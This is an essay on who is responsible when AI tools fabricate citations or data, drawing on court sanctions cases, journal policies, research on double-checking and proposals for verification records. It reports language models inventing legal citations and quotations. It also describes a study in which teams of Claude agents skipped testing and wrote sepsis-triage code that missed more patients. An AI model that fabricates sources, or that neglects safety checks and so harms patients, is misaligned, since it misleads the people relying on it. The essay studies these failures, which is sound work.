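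The second filter was a program that looked only at the text of a reference. Given one real and one fabricated reference, it would rank them correctly about 88% of the time, or 83% when the fabrication came from a model it had not been trained on. Fabricated references tended to list fewer authors, which was one clue. Such a program could help an editor decide which references to look up first. It would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because it might rate a real article with one author as suspicious.

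The share of published biomedical papers with a fabricated reference was higher in early 2026 than in 2025, even though models had improved. One likely explanation is that more authors now use AI. If a model invents references a third as often but authors ask it for six times as many, and check them no more carefully, the number of fakes still doubles. Many of the papers published in early 2026 were also written months earlier, so the audit may not yet reflect the models available when they were published.

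## Who answers when an AI component made it up?

When a language model invents a court decision or a measurement, it is the originator of the fabrication, as the technician was with the eight mouse samples. But no authority can reprimand a language model, take away its licence or bar it from federal grants. Courts and journals have therefore looked to the people who used or passed on its output, and sometimes to their employers. They have not agreed on what to do about people who did not know AI was involved.

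### How an AI originator differs from a human one

A scientist who fabricates data risks their career, as Schön did, and the model by Dömötör and colleagues relies on this kind of risk to deter cheating. A language model has no career, and no reputation of its own to lose in a particular exchange. Its developer has a reputation, but one invented citation among millions of answers barely affects it. Punishment can reduce AI fabrications only by changing what people do, such as how developers train the systems or how carefully users check the output.

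A person who made up a result can also explain what happened, although they may lie. If a user asks a language model where it found a legal case it cited, the answer is more generated text and may be as false as the citation. A saved log of the system's searches would be better evidence.

Such explanations can mislead, as a Pennsylvania trademark dispute shows. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, found at least eight false citations in a motion. The lead lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, asked the law clerk who had done the research to account for them, and the clerk supplied a spreadsheet explaining each one. At least two AI detectors rated the explanations as 100% AI-generated, but detectors can be wrong about human prose, so this is weak evidence about who wrote the spreadsheet. Judge Kearney objected that Anderson had used software to evaluate the clerk's work instead of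 reading the cases.

For the people downstream, much stays the same. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, express this as a condition on any scientific claim g. O(g) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the work an AI system did. V(g) is 1 if humans have completed the necessary verification and 0 if they have not. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for the claim, and P(g) is 1 if they present it as justified. The condition is

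P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

A claim may be presented as justified only if humans have verified it and at least one identifiable person answers for it. This condition does not include O(g), so it is the same whether a postdoc or a language model analysed the mouse data. A claim can meet the condition and still be false, and under the framework the amount of verification depends on the claim.

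Replacing a postdoc with a language model does change who can belong to R(g), because a postdoc can and an AI system cannot. The professor loses a person who could have answered for the analysis, and must take on that responsibility or give it to someone else.

### What courts, journals and preprint servers require

In US federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates language models. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments have support in existing law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Lawyers cannot delegate this duty. Kearney explains that carelessness is enough for a violation in the federal courts of Pennsylvania. Some other courts require more than carelessness when the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the problem.

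The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule requiring a certificate that either nobody had used generative AI or a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Many commenters thought that existing duties already covered the problem, and the court dropped the proposal. The certificate might still have helped people further down the chain, because a signer who did not know whether a colleague had used AI would have had to ask before honestly certifying that nobody had.

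In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, a later decision of the same court, Elrod (2026) writes that the problem of AI-invented citations is getting worse. By 18 February 2026, one database listed 239 American cases in which lawyers had submitted such material. Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the databases she named, could not find the quotations, and fined her $2,500, partly because she had been evasive.

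Scientific journals agree on who is responsible for AI-generated material, but their rules for using AI differ. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 discussion among editors of statistics and medical journals. The policies they described exclude AI systems from authorship and hold the named authors responsible for everything. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, requires authors to identify the tool, its version, and the date and purpose of use, and discourages using AI for references. The *Annals of Statistics* had no specific AI policy and relied on its general standards.

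The editors considered invented references unacceptable, and Minge Xie, one of the editors, had rejected a manuscript after finding an invented reference in it. But they identified no reliable way to detect or punish undisclosed AI use, and relied heavily on authors' honesty. Rejection is also a mild penalty, since the author can remove the reference and submit the paper elsewhere.

Some peer reviewers for ICML, a machine learning conference, worked under a policy that prohibited language models. In 2026, the organisers used hidden prompts to identify reviews that appeared to break this policy, then rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with those reviews. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that detecting a model's involvement does not establish which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could defend them.

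AI systems can also pose as authors on preprint servers. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) reports that arXiv does not let AI systems submit papers directly, but it also describes an experiment called Project Rachel, in which an automated identity published over a dozen papers, collected citations and was invited to review for a journal. The paper proposes giving each AI author a public identifier linked to the verified identity of at least one human operator. If a paper turned out to contain fabricated data, readers would know whom to ask. But the identifier would not show whether that person had checked anything, and an operator who wanted to deceive people could choose not to register.

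### Five lawyers and one chatbot

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama made the most detailed attempt to sort out who should answer for an AI fabrication. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, filed two motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him hand over information. Johnson's lawyers noticed that five citations in the motions looked invented. The judge, Anna Manasco, searched for them and could not find them either.

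William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and inserted what it produced. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors in the additions and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. The head of the practice group, William Lunsford, did not read the first motion. He looked mainly at the facts and headings of the second and approved it about fifteen minutes after receiving it.

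| Who | Part in the motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Used ChatGPT and added the citations unchecked | Sanctioned |
| Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions without checking the additions | Sanctioned |
| Lunsford | Supervised the team and let Cranford put his name on both motions | Sanctioned |
| Daniel Chism | Received drafts by email but did no work on them; his name was on the first motion | Released |
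| Lynette Potter | Had no involvement; Cranford put her name on the second motion by mistake | Released |
| Butler Snow | Employed all five | Released |

Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it exempts motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. Alabama's rule against false statements to a court covers only lawyers who make them knowingly. She was left with the court's inherent power to punish abuses, which requires bad faith or its equivalent, not simple recklessness.

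She had little difficulty judging Reeves's conduct. Courts had repeatedly warned lawyers about invented citations, and in June 2023 his firm had told its lawyers that a language model's output could look perfectly researched and be entirely wrong. The firm required them to get written permission to use such tools for research and to check the results fully. Reeves admitted that he knew of the firm's limits and had not followed them.

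Cranford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. Manasco still found Cranford's conduct equivalent to bad faith, because he had made no effort to check the citations and even a spot check would have exposed the problem. That finding is hard to defend because he apparently believed the citations were real, though the ease of checking them makes his failure more careless. On an ordinary motion, Manasco could have found that he violated Rule 11 without finding bad faith, and she called his conduct a "textbook" violation of that rule. The exemption seems to have led her to describe his conduct more harshly.

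Comparing Lunsford with Chism helps explain Lunsford's treatment. Both had their names on the first motion, and neither had read it. But Chism was a junior lawyer who supervised nobody, and there was no sign that he had let anyone sign for him. Lunsford had let Cranford use his name, and had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. He told the court that his group expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. Manasco also faulted him for asking to miss the hearing before he found out how serious the problem was.

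She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their other pending cases. She thought fines had failed to deter other lawyers. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points, but she called this "a stroke of pure luck". She argued that a lighter penalty for being right would tempt lawyers who were already confident of their conclusions to skip checking their citations.

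Manasco chose carefully whom to punish but gave all three the same penalties. Reeves, who had ignored a warning about a tool he knew he was using, deserved more blame than Cranford, who had trusted a supervisor. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether severe public sanctions, which can alter careers, are the right response to such errors at all.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can understand and control it well enough. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that if it causes harm, it may be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Society must then either do without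 such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

The argument fits the act of invention quite well. Nobody at Butler Snow or at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided to invent *Greer v. Warden*, one of the five citations. A human researcher who had invented it would deserve most of the blame, but there was no such person in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

But a false citation does harm only after somebody uses it, and Reeves had full control over whether he used one. He could not have predicted which citations ChatGPT would invent, but he could have looked up each one before inserting it. If a person can check output before publishing it, its unpredictability creates no gap in responsibility for publishing it.

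A responsibility gap is more plausible when inspection is impossible or too slow to be practical. Suppose an AI system runs the mouse study's instrument, writes the only record of its readings and invents eight of them. If nobody kept the samples, the professor has nothing to check the numbers against. Whoever chose to let the system write the only record might still be to blame if the risk was foreseeable. If it was not, Matthias's gap would be real, and the professor could be accountable for correcting the paper without being to blame.

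### Who absorbs the blame?

Madeleine Elish described almost the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

Cranford was the human nearest to the court, but he had considerable control. He had access to legal databases, and nobody had told him not to look up the cases, but he was not in the habit of questioning his supervisors' work.

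*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, is a better example. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT for two briefs and did not verify the results. Michael Doell, a junior lawyer at another firm, was assigned to make limited edits to Seth's work without reviewing the law in it. Doell's superiors did not read the briefs. The court found that Doell had violated Rule 11 because he signed the briefs, but it called his position "untenable" and imposed no further sanction.

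The clerk in the Pennsylvania case was also in a weak position. She had recently graduated, and Anderson fired her for using AI. Although the clerk had used the tools and assured Anderson that she had checked the citations, Kearney called the firing "a misallocation of responsibility". He thought that new lawyers can fairly expect supervision, and that Anderson had reacted to her own failure by removing a subordinate.

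Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against assuming that whoever was closest to the AI system, or last in the chain, had a real chance to stop the error. An investigator would need to find out whether that person had the time, access and authority to check. Lack of time is a weak excuse for someone who controls the schedule. Anderson complained that the court had given her three business days to prepare the motion, but Kearney noted that the dispute had begun months earlier.

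### Must someone own each judgment?

Ye, a computer scientist at Peking University, thinks asking whether someone used AI misses the deeper problem of "unowned judgment". This arises when an evaluation, claim or decision shaped by AI enters important work and nobody is prepared to stand behind it. Ye would have institutions identify the judgments that matter most and require that, for each one, a person can explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

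A peer reviewer might ask a language model for criticisms of a paper. If one criticism is that the sample is too small, and the reviewer works through the statistics and agrees, Ye would accept the objection. If the reviewer pastes it in without being able to defend it, nobody owns the judgment, even though the reviewer is formally responsible for the report.

A requirement that people be able to explain their work addresses what went wrong in cases like *Johnson v. Dunn* better than a disclosure rule does. If Reeves had written "ChatGPT supplied these cases" in the margin, Cranford would have had a useful warning, but the cases would still have been false. Having to explain each cited decision would have forced Reeves to look it up.

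However, someone can sincerely own a judgment based on fabricated data. Batlogg could explain and defend the physics in Schön's papers, and Green could have explained why canvassing might change voters' minds. Being able to defend a claim shows that a person understands it, but doesn't show that anyone took the measurements. For data, Ye's requirement therefore needs something like the verification condition Stoyanov and Ilieva propose.

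Ye also wants institutions to let people disclose AI use without automatically losing credit. A study of Chinese newsrooms that Ye cites found that journalists were reluctant to discuss their AI use with colleagues, who might see it as laziness or a lack of editorial rigour. Such fears can keep the next person in the chain from learning that AI was used. Anderson's new policy of immediate dismissal for AI violations could have the same effect, because a clerk who has broken the rule has a strong reason to hide it.

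### Should employers and developers answer too?

Employers decide how much time people have, who supervises whom and whether anyone must check citations before filing. They can also afford to compensate the people harmed. Rule 11 reflects this by making a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. The special master in *Lacey v. State Farm* likewise made two firms pay and penalised no individual lawyer.

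Manasco released Butler Snow because she judged only the firm's own conduct and thought it had acted reasonably. The firm had warned its lawyers early. Afterwards it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings, and the reviewers found no other fabrications.

Arguably, the firm should have been held responsible as well. Butler Snow had no policy on whose names should appear on a filing, and it admitted it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them. Cranford's habit of not checking his supervisors' citations was part of how his group worked. The firm's rules addressed the use of AI but had done little to ensure that lawyers checked work their colleagues passed to them.

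ComplexDiscovery reports that an appeals panel was less sympathetic to another firm. One of the firm's lawyers had used Google's AI search tool for the first appellate brief she ever filed, and four of the authorities she cited did not exist. The firm said it had been "unaware" of what she had done, which surprised the panel. An employer that gives a beginner such a task can reasonably be expected to read the result.

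The argument for holding developers responsible is that they profit from systems they know invent things, and they can reduce the problem for every user at once. Kalai and colleagues showed that training that rewards guessing contributes to the problem. Elrod notes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot. If better models make the remaining errors harder for users to notice, leaving all the responsibility with users becomes less reasonable.

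On the other hand, a developer cannot know that a particular answer will end up in a court filing, while the lawyer knows and can look up the case. Developers also warn users about mistakes, but a general warning is a weaker defence for a product sold specifically for legal research. The clerk in the Pennsylvania case said she had mainly used two such products.

Rule 11 allows sanctions only against lawyers, law firms and parties, so a judge could not use it to make a developer pay. Someone harmed by an invented citation would have to bring a separate claim against the developer. A developer could owe compensation for a product that invents sources unusually often, and the lawyer could still face discipline for not checking them.

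### Is it reckless to pass on unchecked output?

Someone who knows that material came from a language model and passes it on unchecked is now usually being reckless. Recklessness in the new American misconduct rule means indifference to a known risk. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risks of unverified AI output is no longer an excuse for lawyers, if it ever was. Journals have given researchers similar warnings. Using AI only to correct spelling is much less risky, but a person who asks it for references or data and publishes them unread is ignoring a well-known risk.

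The misconduct rule's definition of fabrication does not clearly settle whether reporting a model's invented measurements counts as fabrication. A researcher who reported them might argue that nobody had made them up, so the risk was error rather than fabrication. An institution could answer that the researcher had reported results no one obtained.

A third link who does not know about the AI is in a different position. Courts have mostly found such people at fault, but have disagreed about how seriously to treat them:

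- In Kansas, all five lawyers who signed the briefs violated Rule 11, though only Seth knew about ChatGPT. The court released Doell and sanctioned the other four in proportion to their roles.
- In Pennsylvania, Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer who signed and filed Anderson's motion, had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a lawyers' association. Anderson had to pay $4,000 from her own money.
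- In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

These rulings treat signing without checking as a fault in itself, whatever produced the error. That is reasonable, because a tired human can also misquote a case. But it makes these lawyers careless, not necessarily reckless, since a lawyer may know that some lawyers use AI badly without knowing of a risk in a particular brief.

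A person's view of the risk depends on what they know. Few biomedical papers contain a detected fabricated reference, so a coauthor with no other information would have had little reason for alarm, but one who knew that a chatbot had supplied the references would have had much more. Someone who doesn't know where references came from can still see warning signs. Lunsford described it as "atypical" for Reeves to add legal citations as a supervisor. Cranford might have wondered where they had come from, though a senior colleague's help is not very suspicious.

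Ignorance is no longer a good defence once somebody has found one false citation. Anderson's opponent identified an invented quotation on 18 November 2025, the same day her firm discovered that the clerk had used AI in two other cases without disclosing it. A week later Anderson filed another brief without reviewing the first. By then she knew of a specific risk, so it is fair to call her conduct reckless.

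Some courts have begun to expect even opposing lawyers to watch for fabrications. In September 2025 a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations, but refused to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not alerted it to the problem. ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language about opponents who miss such errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes another case, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which judges fined a lawyer $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors. Opponents have good reason to read the cases cited against them, but they never vouched for the brief, so any fault of theirs is much smaller than that of the lawyer who signed it.

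The courts' strictness depends on signers being able to check what they sign, which researchers often can't do. Every lawyer in these chains could look up the cited decisions, usually within minutes. A scientific coauthor can check a reference list the same way, and it would be reasonable to expect at least one author to do so. But the statistician in the membrane study could not open the instrument files, and would have had no better access if an AI system had invented the ten extra rows. A coauthor in that position can still ask whether an AI system produced or altered any of the data.

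## How should checking be divided along a chain?

Coauthors who cannot open the original records depend on someone else to check them. Adding people to a chain makes it safer only to the extent that they check separately. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of fabrications, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the second and third rely on the first, 40% get through, although readers would see three reviewers in both cases.

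Careful reviewers can also fail together because they all read the same manuscript. Suppose 30% of fabrications, like the eight invented mouse values, leave no trace in the manuscript, and each reviewer catches six in seven of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but the three together miss just over 30%. A fourth reviewer would make almost no difference, while one person comparing the numbers with the instrument files could find fabrications that none of the reviewers can see.

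### When anyone could do the check

Some checks need doing only once, and several people could do them. For example, anyone working with LaCour could have phoned his supposed survey firm. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game with n people. Anyone who checks loses c. One check is enough to protect everyone, but if nobody checks, each person loses b, which is more than c. Each person would rather check than have nobody check, but would most like someone else to do it.

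Suppose everyone behaves alike, and each skips the check with probability q. A person who checks loses c for certain. A person who skips it loses b only if the other n − 1 people skip it too, which costs b × qⁿ⁻¹ on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if these two losses are equal, so

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the probability that nobody checks is

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If checking costs a quarter of what each person stands to lose, the results are as follows.

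| People who could check | Chance that each one does | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Each person also loses c on average, the same as if they had always done the check themselves, so five people lose 5c in total. If they agreed that one of them would check, the group would lose only c and the check would always happen. That arrangement is also stable, because the person chosen would rather check than lose b, and the others have no reason to check too. But the players have no way to settle who should check unless somebody names a person.

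Real people do not follow the formula closely. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people, who each played the game once, and found that willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost of volunteering discouraged people only in the smallest groups. The model is therefore better at explaining how a check can go undone when everyone wants it done than at predicting how often this will happen.

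The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* differed slightly from Diekmann's players, who gamble that someone else will act. Each lawyer believed that a colleague had already checked the citations or would check them. Naming the person responsible for checking would have helped with that mistake too.

### Do people check less when someone else is checking?

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for it in people working alongside a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, and all of them were correct for the first three-quarters of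 the session. After that, the researchers left five defects unmarked, as if the robot had missed them.

Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it and reported the same high effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot looked without really seeing. If so, time spent on a check is poor evidence of its quality. The finding is tentative because the sample was small and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, whereas a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

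*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports more encouraging results from two later experiments. People searched noisy images for a rare target, the letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In one experiment, the second person could not see what the first had marked. These pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people working independently, each with a 40% success rate, would together find about 64%, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. They took about twice as long in total and raised more false alarms.

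In the other experiment, the second person saw marks that the researchers had again scripted and attributed to an excellent partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks disappeared in the last quarter of the session, second inspectors found 3.1 of nine targets, about the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Pairs still found about six, so a second inspection was clearly worthwhile, even though seeing a colleague's marks may have made people quicker.

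The effect may be larger when people are busy. Cymek describes an earlier simulation of a chemical plant in which participants did quality control alongside two other tasks. Only those who could see a reliable partner's results cut their own checking substantially. A professor reading a postdoc's analysis between teaching and grant applications is probably more like these participants than like someone whose only task is to look for the letter E.

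Hospitals have much more experience with second checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double check. Nurses at least partly followed the rule almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose before the colleague had worked it out. Among doses that required a double check, there was no significant link between checking and errors.

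Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check better when they have decided a check is worthwhile. But the nurses chose whether to double-check, so those who did might also have been more careful in other ways.

Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks lower error rates. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals shouldn't give up independent checks because the studies were weak, provided they used the checks judiciously. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson,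 2018) supports that position. It found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses in a simulated case.

The time that double-checking takes is easier to establish. Each double check at the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. If those checks also took 6.4 minutes each, hospitals spent roughly 125 hours for each error they avoided. That might be reasonable for a dangerous drug, but it would be a lot for a vitamin. Research groups also have to choose between checking everything superficially and checking a few important things properly.

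### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Teams of AI systems can leave checks undone too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming jobs to single AI agents and to teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders wrote one part each. The study tested whether a team would notice and fix a harmful result as reliably as one agent working alone. The agents were not fabricating anything.

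One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Programs written by teams tended to catch fewer sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

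The second job was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's good behaviour when working alone, or in one kind of team task, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to 4 points in a statistical analysis that accounted for these three behaviours. In the news task, the same analysis explained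 only a small part of the gap. The researchers did not control which teams ran tests, so the sepsis result does not prove that skipping tests caused the harm. They also used one of the five tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- agents reviewing each other's parts, even with instructions to look for safety problems
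- a shared group chat, although it partly helped two models on the sepsis task
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program
- telling coders to report any concern to the manager.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what a safe program had to do, and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. Together, these measures brought teams close to single agents on almost every model. Each measure alone helped some models but not others. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients and missing the cost target by more.

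Telling every coder that it was responsible for everything failed where naming one agent often succeeded. That instruction resembles the joint responsibility in ALLEA's code of conduct. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude, and people may behave differently. But their result agrees with the volunteer's dilemma, and it also suggests that the person named needs the authority to act. A junior coauthor who must check the data has little power to do so if they cannot demand the files from a senior coauthor.

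### Naming a checker and opening the records

Assigning each check to one person takes almost no effort, and it is the natural remedy when everyone assumes someone else has done the check. Its main weakness is that the person assigned may be the one who made the error. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the lawyers' rule was that whoever added a citation checked it, so only Reeves was responsible for checking the citations Reeves had added. The checker should be someone other than the supplier, and should know what to compare with what. An instruction to "match these values to the instrument files" is therefore better than "make sure the data are right," which someone could take to mean rereading a spreadsheet.

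The checker also needs the original data. A journal could require at least one author besides the data collector to hold the raw data. This would have stopped both Surgisphere papers, since the company would not show its records even to independent auditors. It might not have stopped the 2012 *PNAS* paper on signing at the top, because a coauthor who asked Ariely for the raw data could have received the same false spreadsheet. The coauthor would have needed a copy straight from the insurer. The rule should therefore also specify where the second author gets the data.

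This takes more effort. Someone must arrange permissions, protect confidential information and store the files, and a large study might need weeks of legal work. Supervised viewing, which would have been enough for Green, often takes less effort. Either arrangement provides a second check only if the second author opens the file.

### Writing down who checked what

Contribution statements usually list who designed the study, collected the data and wrote the text. They could also list who verified each main result and what they checked it against. Such a statement takes minutes to write and doesn't detect fabrication by itself, but it would make a missing check obvious while there was still time to do it. In the Lacey case, three lawyers would have noticed that nobody had checked the citations if they had had to fill in a line labeled "citations checked by".

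People may fill in the line without doing the check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of hospital research, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip it. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff preparing an opioid completed a median of one of the seven items on the double check.

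A specific entry about a check is harder to write thoughtlessly than a vague one. An investigator can later test "A.B. matched 18 of the 60 concentrations to the instrument files on 3 March", and a false entry of that kind would be a plain lie, whereas "A.B. verified the data" could mean almost anything. A specific entry also protects an honest checker, who can show exactly what they did and what they never undertook to do.

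Provenance records show where material came from. A note on Copeland's outline saying that AI tools had helped produce it might have led the associate to look up every case. For data, the most useful records are generated automatically, such as an instrument's time-stamped output. An organisation that supplies a file can also publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. With a fingerprint from the insurer, Mazar could have checked in seconds whether her file was the one the company had sent, without anyone revealing a customer's details. But a fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since the fingerprint was computed, so it would not reveal eight invented numbers that the technician had typed in before then.

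Journals are not yet well equipped to collect such information. In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) propose that submission systems keep a machine-readable record of which parts of a paper AI helped with and how. They know of no widely accepted standard for such a record.

### Automated reference checks

A program that looks up every reference is one of the easiest remedies. It would have flagged *Booth v. Allstate* and the books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. To catch false quotations as well, it would have to retrieve each source and compare the text.

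False alarms are the main drawback of checking. Going by the *Lancet* audit, about one biomedical reference in 10,000 was a detectable fake in early 2026. If a checker caught every fake but also flagged 1% of genuine references, perhaps because of misspelt titles, an editor would see about a hundred false alarms for every fake and might well start to ignore the flags. Authors are better placed to deal with them. At 50 references per paper, they would have to clear about one false alarm every two papers, and they should already have the flagged article.

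### How many items should an auditor check?

Nobody can check every item by hand, but a random sample can be enough to show that some are fabricated. If 5% of items are fabricated, the probability that n randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. An auditor who checks 59 random items therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one fabrication. If only 1% are fabricated, the auditor must check 299 items for the same chance.

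These figures assume that a check always recognises a false item. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, the auditor needs 99 checks instead of 59. They also assume a large collection. In the mouse study, where 8 of the 60 values are invented, matching 18 randomly chosen values to the instrument files takes an afternoon at most and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one invented value.

Sampling is much less useful when a small collection contains a single fake. To have a 95% chance of finding one invented reference among 50, an author would have to check 48 of them, so it makes sense to check all 50.

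Journals or universities could also choose whole papers at random and ask for the original records. If they audited one paper in ten, someone who fabricated a single paper would have a 90% chance of escaping an audit, while someone who fabricated 20 would have only a 12% chance. Random audits are better at stopping repeat offenders such as Schön than at catching one bad decision. Because everyone knows the papers are chosen at random, a request for records doesn't imply suspicion, which removes the awkwardness that kept Green from asking for LaCour's data. Audits also raise the risk of detection, which in the model by Dömötör and colleagues reduces the penalty needed to deter potential cheats.

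An audit of experimental data could take days, and somebody would have to pay for it. The auditor should also wait until the authors have submitted the paper before announcing which sample will be checked. Otherwise, the authors will take special care only with that sample.

### Verification debt

All these remedies compete for the same time, and AI is adding to the work. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 230,322 submissions to the preprint server arXiv between January and August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. If reviewers had just enough time to check every submission in 2025, and their capacity has not changed, they can now check about 79% of submissions. This is the simplest case of a model in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026), where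 the share of claims that reviewers verify is their capacity divided by the work required. As that share falls, authors' incentives shift from making a paper right to making it look good.

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how the same problem builds up inside a single project. Verification debt is the checking that someone still has to do before others can rely on a piece of work. An unchecked idea from a language model creates no debt while everyone treats it as a guess, but it does once a researcher builds on it, for instance by designing an experiment around it. This is so even if the idea is true. Each further step makes a mistake more damaging and its source harder to trace.

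Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research groups keep a map of their claims, sources, assumptions and tests. The map would show whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, what depends on it, and who has checked it. Important items would have a named reviewer. At certain points, called decision gates, the project could continue only if someone had checked everything the next step relied on or an accountable person had explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

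The mouse study could have a gate between the spreadsheet and the graph. The postdoc would see that nobody had compared the sixty values with the instrument files, and would either compare them or ask the professor to sign for the omission. The professor might be uncomfortable enough about signing to order the check instead. The proposal also helps a group decide what to check first, since a value that ten later claims depend on matters more than one in a footnote.

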